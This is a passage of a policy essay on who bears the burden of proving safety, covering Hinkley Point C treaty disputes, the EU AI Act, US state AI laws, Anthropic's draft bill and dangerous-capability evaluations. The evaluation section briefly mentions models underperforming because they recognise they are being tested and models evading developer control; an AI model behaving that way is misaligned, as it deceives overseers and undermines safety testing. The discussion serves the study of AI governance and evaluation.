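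The Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee examines whether countries have kept to the treaty. In 2016 it found that Britain should have notified countries that might be affected by the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station, because nobody could rule out significant harm abroad from a major accident. When the opposition asked what the finding meant for the project, the minister, Andrea Leadsom, replied that the treaty's member countries still had to adopt it (Parallel Parliament, *Hinkley Point C Power Station*, 2016). In December 2016 Britain wrote to Ireland, repeating that significant harm was unlikely but asking whether notification would be useful at that stage (Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, 2018). The committee later asked Britain to consider refraining from further work at the site, according to the Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*.

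The member countries met in Minsk in June 2017 and did not endorse the finding, but they did not rule on the British evidence either. The finding was part of a single draft decision that also covered other countries, including Belarus, where Lithuania strongly opposed a new plant at Ostrovets. The countries could not agree on the whole decision, so they postponed it. The EU and its members regretted the delay in a statement in the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2017). EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017) complained that the outcome left countries with no legal precedent to follow.

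A few days later, on 19 June, a different committee adopted findings criticising Britain over Hinkley Point (Oireachtas, 2017). It oversees compliance with the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public a right to take part in environmental decisions. The committee wrote that authorities must consider how large the effects of an accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small" (quoted in the Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*). The British government replied that it was confident the plant would have no significant adverse effect on any other country.

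In July 2017 Britain nevertheless sent Germany its current environmental information and gave it twelve weeks to comment. In the covering letter, *Espoo Implemenation Committee Recommendations* (2017), the British energy ministry (BEIS) noted that the countries in Minsk had not endorsed the committee's recommendations, and denied any breach of the treaty. But it promised to tell Germany about any application for a material change to the project, even if Britain expected no significant effects abroad.

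The member countries took up the matter again in Geneva in February 2019 and adopted a decision on Britain's compliance over Hinkley Point C by a three-quarters majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019). Most of the other decisions at that meeting passed by consensus, and the only other one that needed a vote concerned the plant in Belarus. The failure in Minsk therefore delayed the decision by about twenty months, during which construction at Hinkley Point continued.

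### The objection that nobody can prove zero risk

Governments and developers object that a demand for certainty would stop almost every project. No engineer can exclude every accident at a reactor, a dam or a chemical works, so a rule that treats whatever nobody can exclude as "likely" would cover all of them. Opponents could also keep raising new doubts for as long as they could pay experts. In the Utah case, Kavanaugh blamed strict judicial review for making railways, wind turbines, power lines and housing slower and more expensive to build.

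In 2019 the Dutch Council of State applied the European court's ruling on nitrogen and struck down the national programme. According to press reports at the time, this held up about 18,000 building and infrastructure projects. Many of them would have added only tiny amounts of nitrogen, but the protected sites were already overloaded, and the programme had justified allowing any more by promising future cuts.

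The standard of "no reasonable scientific doubt" does not require zero risk. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the European court in *Waddenzee*, wrote that the law does not require absolute certainty, which is almost impossible to attain. The doubt has to be reasonable and scientific, so a critic must give some evidence or describe some mechanism. A government can still approve a project that fails the assessment if the project serves an overriding public interest and has no alternative, provided the government compensates for the damage elsewhere. It must then admit the harm publicly.

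Many rulings that appear to demand certainty only required a study. For example, the developers of Porthos, a Dutch project to store carbon dioxide under the North Sea, had relied on a general legal exemption for nitrogen released during construction. The Council of State struck down the exemption in November 2022, and newspapers reported that the ruling threatened building work across the country. But the developers also had an assessment of how the project's own small, temporary emissions would affect nearby nature sites. In August 2023 the court accepted that assessment under one of the strictest standards in environmental law and let the project go ahead.

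Courts have good reason to defer to agencies on technical questions, because judges are not nuclear engineers and would often choose badly between rival accident models. But judges don't need that expertise to notice that an analysis is missing. In *New York v. NRC*, they could see that the NRC had not calculated the consequences of a pool fire, even though they could not have done the calculation themselves. Deference is easiest to defend when an agency has examined how its assumption might fail and reached a debatable conclusion. It is much harder to defend when the agency has only asserted the assumption, because there is no analysis to defer to.

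The right threshold also depends on what the losing side has to do. The case for requiring a real risk is strong when doubt leads to refusal, but the threshold can be much lower when doubt leads only to a study or a letter to the neighbours. The English court worried about zero risk in a case where the immediate question was whether Britain had to consult Ireland. Consultation is a small burden when an accident could put farm controls on a country about a thousand kilometres away, even at odds of 1 in 80,000. But An Taisce also asked the court to cancel an approval already granted, and a project that has to stop for a missed consultation can lose years. Notifying Ireland and Germany in 2011, when EDF applied, would have avoided most of that delay.

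## What AI laws require of a developer who denies serious risk

Governments argued for years about whether an accident at Hinkley Point was likely enough to oblige Britain to notify its neighbours. The EU's AI Act avoids a similar argument about the largest AI models by presuming that any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power presents systemic risk. A company that disagrees has to explain why. American state laws mostly require a company to publish its own view of the risk and not to lie about it.

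### The presumption from computing power

The Act sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold. If the same model is trained on 20 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the presumption applies.

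Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but it is easy to estimate. Companies also know roughly how much they will use before they start, because they have to reserve the chips.

*Article 52*, in the official text on the European Commission's website, gives a provider (the company that puts the model on the European market) two weeks to notify the Commission from the day the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate training compute before the main training run, report the estimate to two significant figures and describe how they reached it. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep counting, since later training adds to the total.

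### Arguing that a large model is an exception

Under Article 52(2), the provider may submit with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. A provider can use this right in two ways.

The provider can argue that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act treats systemic risk as specific to such capabilities, so a model without them has no systemic risk in the legal sense. The guidelines call for whatever the provider knows about the model's abilities, including its scores on standard tests (benchmarks). They strongly advise adding any other relevant information, such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will be able to use.

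A provider may have to make this argument before the model exists, because the notification can come before training. The guidelines therefore accept forecast scores, such as those extrapolated from smaller models. A forecast is weaker evidence than a test, but it can soon be checked against the trained model.

The argument compares the model with its competitors rather than measuring it against any particular harm. The Commission expects the bar to rise as the most advanced models improve. When a rival releases a better model, a developer can more easily argue that its own is no longer among the most advanced, even if it could help someone make a weapon just as much as before. The Commission can partly correct for this by designating a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

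A provider can also concede that its model is among the most capable but argue that it presents no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the provider cannot base this argument on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because the risk is still there and somebody has to keep assessing it. The European Court of Justice took the same approach to protective measures in *People Over Wind*. Showing that few people will use the model would not be enough either, because the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers foreseeable harm to public health or security, which does not depend on a large number of users.

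Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject the provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not shown that its model poses no systemic risk. The provider must therefore both produce evidence and persuade the Commission. Under the guidelines, arguments against the presumption about capabilities must "manifestly" call it into question, a demanding standard. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

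An older EU law on large digital platforms, the Digital Markets Act, has a nearly identical exception. In September 2023 the Commission applied it to Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, accepting that they were not "gateways" between businesses and consumers although all three met the numerical thresholds. It rejected similar arguments from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and an EU court upheld the rejection in 2024. Those disputes concerned how businesses and consumers use a service, which a company can document from its own records, but it is harder to document what an AI model could do if someone misused it.

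A provider must meet the requirements for models with systemic risk from the moment its model qualifies, unless and until the Commission tells it that its arguments have succeeded. By contrast, an American food company that declares its own ingredient safe needs to do nothing more unless the FDA objects.

After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. The EPA's no-migration rules similarly require reporting a failed prediction before any harm occurs. The duty matters for AI models because a provider can make a finished model more capable by training it further or giving it new tools.

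Outsiders may never learn that a provider has used this route. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments it has accepted or rejected. A model the Commission had cleared would be missing from the list, as would a model whose provider had never notified the Commission.

To judge such claims consistently, the Commission needs a way to tell which models are among the most advanced. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by its research centre, includes one proposal for comparing a provider's model with the leaders on one or a few measures of general capability. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a statistical method called principal components analysis can condense many scores into these measures. This would make it harder for a provider to choose only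 the benchmarks on which its model does badly. But a general measure could miss a model that is mediocre at most things and unusually good at one dangerous thing.

### Products that their makers classify as low-risk

The AI Act allows a second claim of no hazard, about finished products rather than the models inside them. The Act normally treats AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for listed uses in sensitive areas such as employment, education, policing and access to essential services. Under Article 6(3), a provider can classify such a system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also do something limited, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human decision.

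A program that puts job applications into a standard layout could qualify, unless it also builds profiles of the applicants. The Act always treats a system in these areas as high-risk if it profiles people.

The provider decides this without needing anyone's approval. Article 6(4) requires it to document its assessment before it sells the system, to show the document to national authorities if they ask, and to register the system in a public EU database. An authority that doubts the assessment can investigate, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules.

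The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the Act, would have abolished the registration. The EU's data-protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. Parliament and the member states kept the requirement but simplified what providers have to enter. The law firm summary *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that providers must still document their assessments. The digital-rights group EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the shorter entries will make it hard to track AI systems across the EU.

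The database may be the only way for outsiders to learn that a provider has made the claim. Journalists or researchers who find a suspicious entry can ask an authority to look at the file. With less information in each entry, they will find it harder to tell which ones are suspicious.

Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption may also be narrower than companies expect under the draft guidelines, on which the Commission was taking comments until July. Companies have time to adjust, because the exempted duties begin only on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, under the amendments described in the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

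### The reasons a developer has to give

A provider whose model has systemic risk can still say that the risk is acceptably small. It must assess and reduce the risk, and can follow a voluntary code to show that it has done so. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company that signs agrees to send the Commission's AI Office a report on every such model.

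The company must consider at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The developer cannot drop one of these risks from its list because it seems improbable, and must also look for others. The IAEA applies the same rule to reactor designers who claim to have practically eliminated an accident.

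The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin the company has allowed for mistakes and for later improvements in the model. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. This is valuable because the company has to say in advance what would prove it wrong.

Along with its test results, the company must report how it ran and scored each test and how hard it tried to bring out the model's best performance. It must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can see more than the final score. Samwald and colleagues say a company can show that a test is sound by, among other ways, using a large enough sample and measuring the test's statistical power, or detection power, which companies in other fields seldom report.

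The Code sets no numerical limit on risk, however. Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and then decides whether its model meets them. It may express the risk as a probability or in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely". In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the limit, and an aircraft maker has to argue that a catastrophic failure is rarer than that.

The company does not need permission to release the model, but it must give the AI Office the report by the time of release. It can deliver the full version up to 15 working days later if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and has an interim report with the reasons for proceeding. The company must update the report when something undermines those reasons, such as a serious incident or a new way of using the model. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.

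Independent outsiders must normally test the model as well. A company that looks for qualified testers and cannot find any may proceed without them, but has to allow for the extra uncertainty. A company can also skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the reference model. It has to show three things for the risk in question:

1. It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
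2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. It knows of no other difference between the models, or other reason, that would materially increase the risk.

This is read-across applied to AI models. It saves a company needless work when it releases a slightly smaller version of a model it has already assessed. As with chemicals, the danger is that two models may be alike in other ways but differ in the property that matters. If the reference model scores 98% on a benchmark, a much more capable model might also score 98%, because the test has almost no harder questions left. The two would look equally safe on that benchmark, so the company's case would depend on what it knows about other differences between them.

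The rule for choosing a reference model also has a weakness. A model normally has to go through the full assessment before it can serve as one, but a company can also use a model it sold before the Code appeared in July 2025, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. American food law makes a similar allowance for long use, which is how trans fat stayed in food for decades. A year on sale without a disaster is likewise little evidence that an AI model won't cause rare harms.

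### Publishing the risk in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk through disclosure. It defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of several dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control.

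A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and managing these risks. When it releases a new frontier model (one of the most capable), it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment, including the results and how much outsiders took part. It must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

None of this requires the developer to prove that its model is safe. Under this law, a company could publish an honest assessment that found a serious risk and still release the model. The law relies on the prospect that customers, journalists and lawmakers would react.

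The law forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models. A claim of no hazard that breaks this rule can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The rule also covers only statements, so it doesn't apply to a developer that makes no claim about a hazard.

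The ban on false or misleading statements would work best against a company that knew its model was dangerous and denied it. It would work less well against a company that ran a weak test and truthfully reported finding nothing. That company's statement might still be misleading if it presented the result as proof of safety and left out how little the test could have detected. Much would depend on whether a court thought it reasonable to rely on the test.

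New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is now close to California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Later amendments dropped the ban but kept the duties to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Under the ban, the state would still have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable, but the legal question would at least have been the risk itself, whereas compliance with the final law depends mainly on whether the developer made the required disclosures.

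Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond disclosure by adding audits, in which someone other than the developer examines the developer's work. An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan can give a clean report to a developer with a poor plan. To verify a claim that there is no hazard, the auditor would have to judge whether the developer's tests could have found one.

### Two positions in autumn 2026

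In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Asked about the debate, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was up to companies to prove that people could use their services safely, according to *AB'den yapay zeka şirketlerine net mesaj*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. He added that the Commission had sent companies its first requests for information under the AI Act.

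Regnier's statement is broader than the law. A provider has to prove its case to escape classification, and has to assess and reduce systemic risks if it fails, but it does not need a licence. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains. It can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but only if it finds the measure necessary and appropriate, and the provider can challenge the measure in court.

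On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

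Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that, under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order to stop a model, and no other agency could suspend one at all. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

These thresholds closely resemble California's, where the figures of 50 people and $1 billion determine which risks a company has to write about. In Anthropic's draft, they would determine what the government has to show before it can act. They can be very demanding as a condition for a ban, even if they are reasonable for a reporting duty.

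The draft would also require developers to test their models, publish reports and admit independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours. In the terms of the miners' case, the draft would give developers much of the burden of production and the government the burden of persuasion. The press accounts do not specify how certain the judge would have to be.

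Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that harms such as AI-powered fraud would not count. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* says the House bill would let the government halt dangerous models, and that a third proposal is under way in the Senate.

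The draft is also hard to reconcile with what Amodei wrote in June. Turan (2026) reported that he compared AI models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse a model's release "if they do not meet high standards of safety". An aircraft maker has to show that its design meets the standard before anyone may fly in it, and the regulator does not have to persuade a judge that a crash is imminent. Anthropic says that the draft represents the policy framework it published the same month and calls the policies sensible.

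On 5 November the draft was still an early, private text and one of several competing proposals, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### Where the burden should fall

The European and American positions look like opposites partly because they concern different decisions.

| Rule | What the developer has to do | What happens if the evidence is evenly balanced |
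|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 52(2) | Persuade the Commission that a large model presents no systemic risk | The model keeps its extra duties |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Document and register its own view that a product is not high-risk | The developer's view stands unless an authority overturns it |
| California's SB 53 | Publish its assessment and avoid false or misleading statements | The model stays on sale |
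| Anthropic's draft bill | Test, publish and admit evaluators | The model probably stays on sale, since the government is asking for the order |

In the first row, a developer that loses has to do more work, while under Anthropic's draft it has to withdraw its product. It makes sense to demand less evidence of danger before requiring more work than before forcing a withdrawal.

Suppose a model might cause $10 billion of damage. If suspending it would prevent the damage but cost the developer and its customers $100 million, the suspension is worthwhile when the chance of the damage is above 1%. If a thorough assessment costing $1 million would prevent the same damage, it is worthwhile when the chance is above 1 in 10,000. By this measure, a judge who had to find the damage more likely than not would act far too late, but might act in time if finding a serious risk were enough. The meaning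 of "risk" in the bill therefore matters as much as the dollar figure.

The best reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. A company knows what went into a model's training data and can run thousands of tests before anyone outside has seen the model. If the government has to prove danger, a company gains by not running tests that might reveal it, just as Velsicol would have gained if missing studies of inhaled chlordane had counted in its favour. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Mother Jones, doubts that anyone will address the coming risks without rules that change companies' incentives for deciding what to test and fix.

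Developers can object that nobody can prove a general-purpose model harmless, because people use the same model for millions of purposes and an official who feared blame for a disaster could always ask for one more test. A heavy burden of proof also favours the companies with the most money for testing. The Act partly meets this objection by requiring a developer to show only that its model is not among the most capable. A company following the Code has to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which need not be zero.

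The argument for involving a judge is that governments can misuse the power to stop products. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, using export controls, according to The News International. Whether or not that decision was justified, a company has reason to want a court involved if an official can suspend its main product. Requiring that the harm be imminent and very large also lets companies know in advance when the government may intervene.

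A court hearing would be a real obstacle, though. Judges in the nuclear cases only reviewed the agency's decision, but under the draft the judge would make the decision, so the Commerce Department would have to win the technical argument against a company that knew far more about its own model. Delay would also matter, because if a developer publishes a model's parameters, a suspension two weeks later cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

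Congress could adopt a compromise modeled on pesticide law, which divides the burden of proof between the EPA and the manufacturer. An evaluator's warning would shift the burden to the company, which would then have to persuade a judge that its model was safe enough to stay on sale. A company without such a warning would have nothing to prove in court, so it would not need to fear endless demands for proof. But the compromise would work only if evaluators were willing to issue warnings. Under Anthropic's draft, companies could pay evaluators directly, as food companies pay the experts who clear their ingredients. The payment could not depend on the result, but an evaluator might still hope to be hired again.

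## Evaluations offered as proof that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

When an AI developer says that a model is not dangerous, its main evidence is usually a set of tests that the model failed. The developer gives the model tasks related to some harm, such as breaking into a computer network, and reports that it could not do them. The developer then makes an inability argument, concluding that nobody could use the model to cause the harm. Unlike in a drug company's safety trial, the reassuring result is poor performance, which a hurried or clumsy tester would also get.

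### The argument in five steps

Several developers were already testing for dangerous capabilities when Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, spelled out what such tests would have to establish. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. A red team (people who play the attacker) works out how someone could use the model to cause the harm if it had no restrictions.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous work. Any model that could do the dangerous work should be able to do these too.
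3. The developer tries hard to get the model to succeed, for example by training it on human demonstrations of the tasks. This effort is called elicitation.
4. The model still fails.
5. The developer infers that the model cannot cause the harm, and that this will remain true for as long as the model is in use.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is harder than showing that it has one, because the developer has to defend every step of the argument rather than just demonstrate the capability.

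Later in 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) applied the argument to cyberattacks. Their paper, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), describes each threat by an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technically skilled person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developer has to show that the model does not raise this attacker to the next skill level, that of a cybersecurity apprentice.

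Goemans and colleagues stated their risk limit in words instead of numbers because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect a test score to a probability of harm. An AI developer has no equivalent of the aircraft maker's fault tree for converting a result such as "solved 3 of 40 exercises" into the probability of a blackout.

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which introduced this work, says that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument implicitly. Writing the argument out lets a critic say which step is wrong.

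### What can break at each step

The red team may miss a way of causing the harm. Goemans and colleagues address this by separating familiar kinds of cyberattack, which a developer can list and test, from new kinds made possible by AI, which it may not be able to foresee. For the new kinds, they propose watching for attacks after release and revising the argument if one appears. They thus accept that testing before release covers only part of the claim.

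They also suggest testing the easiest attacks first, because a model that cannot manage those probably cannot manage harder ones. This saves a great deal of work, but it assumes that models find the same things hard as people do, and a model's abilities can be uneven. According to Anthropic (2026), its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 did better than the much more capable Claude Mythos 5.1 on one part of a biology test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although Haiku struggled to use the predictions to design new sequences.

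We can infer from a model's failure at a proxy task that it lacks a dangerous capability only if the task is no harder than the real attack. If a model is asked to break into a network on its own and gets stuck halfway, that is some evidence that it cannot attack networks alone, but much weaker evidence that it cannot help a person who knows how to get past the sticking point. For this reason, the cyber template allows for automatic tests, automatic tests with a human overseer, and experiments that measure how much better people do with the model's help.

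An evaluation may include too few attempts to show that a model can't do a task. By the same arithmetic as for a surgeon's clean record, a model that fails a task 50 times out of 50 could still have a success rate of 5.8%. At that rate, an attacker who can make 100 attempts and tell when one has worked would almost certainly succeed. Developers who report an average score on one attempt per task therefore understate the risk from persistent attackers, who are the ones they should worry about.

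Finally, the model may change after the tests, through further training or better scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and check its own work. Clymer and colleagues expect a red team to miss the best scaffolding for any given task because people keep inventing new kinds.

### Elicitation

How well a test detects a dangerous capability depends mostly on elicitation. A model that would succeed with a better prompt, more time or a few hundred worked examples will look harmless to a tester who provides none of these.

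The simplest obstacle is refusal. A model trained to decline dangerous requests will fail a test of dangerous skills even if it has those skills, so testers need a version without that training. The research organisation METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

An ability that the model doesn't show when asked is harder to rule out. Clymer and colleagues think the best check is to train the model on human demonstrations of the task. If it still cannot do the task, it probably lacks the ability. But the demonstrations may be too few or too alike, the training may go wrong for technical reasons, or the model may be able to do the task by a method the demonstrators did not use. The researchers concede that nobody understands well when this check works. A model may also underperform because it recognises that it is being tested,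 or for some other reason, in which case its failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

A test may also miss a dangerous capability because too little money was spent on it. In a test of RNA design, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at the price of the public version. A government laboratory or a well-funded criminal group could spend far more. A developer can answer this objection by running the test at several budgets and showing that the score stops rising at the higher ones.

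Testers can't try everything, so the best protection is a wide margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest also testing easier versions of each task. If a model cannot find a flaw in a toy program even when shown the right page of code, better prompting is unlikely to turn it into an expert hacker. If it fails only the hardest version, a small gain in elicitation could be enough for it to succeed. The AI Security Institute likewise says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. Like drug companies, testers could also use a positive control. They would hide a known ability in a model and check that their methods bring it out.

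Clymer and colleagues rated the argument strong for weak models and weak for powerful ones. Evaluators need little elicitation to be confident that GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, will not cause a catastrophe. But a model that could do half of all paid intellectual work would very likely have some of the skills on the red team's list, so its developer would need a different argument.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

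The most direct way to find out whether a model helps amateurs is to test it with amateurs. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven companies, Anthropic, had reported such a trial by the middle of 2025. Its groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Writing a plan is much easier than working in a laboratory, where cells die and samples get contaminated.

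Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do actual laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, beforehand, in how to use a language model. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had access to the language models.

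The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the participants with language models (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five of those without (6.6%).

The trial was too small to show that language models give novices no help, though a developer could quote these figures as proof of it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% of people would succeed without models and 40% with them. The work was much harder than they expected, and only nine people in the whole trial finished. At the success rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

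Suppose someone thought before the trial that the models were equally likely to double the odds or to make no difference. Learning only that the trial found no significant effect should lower that person's confidence in the doubling to about 40%. The actual counts, 4 against 5, should lower it further, to about 30%. This is a real drop, but it falls well short of showing that the models provide no uplift.

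The intervals support the same conclusion. On the main measure, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of three-quarters in the success rate to a rise of 2.6 times. For a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 novices would succeed at those tasks with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that about 87 would succeed with language models, and the upper end of the interval implies about 155.

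Other results also point towards a modest benefit. Of the participants with models, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Participants with models also grew cells about six days sooner and had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Some of these comparisons were exploratory, and making many comparisons will produce some favourable results by chance, but nearly all of them favoured the participants with models.

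Elicitation also depends on how well the participants used the models. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants with models came to think less of them over the weeks, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. More practised users might have got more out of the same models, but heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users.

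The trial provides good evidence against a very large effect. Many people had inferred from the models' high scores on written biology tests that they would greatly improve a beginner's chances, and forecasters surveyed for the project expected success to rise from 12% to 27%. A careful developer could claim that models of that generation probably did not make a novice more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. This claim has a stated margin, like those in drug trials, but nobody had decided beforehand that 2.6 was small enough to accept.

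The participants also used older models, starting with ones such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, so the success rates do not carry over to someone working alone.

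### "Cannot rule out" and "does not cross"

Because this evidence is so uncertain, developers have begun to state in some cases that they cannot show a model lacks a dangerous capability, rather than claiming that the model lacks it.

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, and Critical if it could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it designated Astra as Critical.

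Anthropic had used the same wording a year earlier. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that required stricter safeguards, so it applied them. The evidence included a trial in which people drafted plans, questioning by experts, and several automated tests of biological knowledge.

Like pesticide law, the wording "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on whoever claims safety, so a model gets the safeguards when the evidence is balanced. The developer also avoids running a huge trial whose result would not change what it does. However, the phrase covers a 2% chance as well as a 60% chance, so outsiders learn little from it about how worried the developer is. A company that used it for every model would be safe from contradiction but would convey nothing. The wording evidently did convey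 something in Astra's case, where the doubt became a finding in under four weeks.

Anthropic still makes a claim of no hazard for its higher threshold on chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. A CB-1 model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. A CB-2 model could take the place of rare human expertise in making new ones.

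Anthropic based its conclusion about CB-1 on the model being about as capable as earlier models that it had already "conservatively" treated as past the threshold. It based its conclusion about CB-2 on automated tests, which showed little difference from Mythos 5.1, and on experts who tried to get useful help from the model and found the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misdescribed research because it had relied on the summaries of papers, and made scientific mistakes that users without expertise did not notice.

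These reasons are specific and checkable, which makes them much better than a bare statement that the risk is low. But they are based on the impressions of a few people. Only three experts gave feedback on how much Mythos 5.1 could help with chemical weapons. If three experts fail to get useful help from a model, a fourth with a better approach might still succeed.

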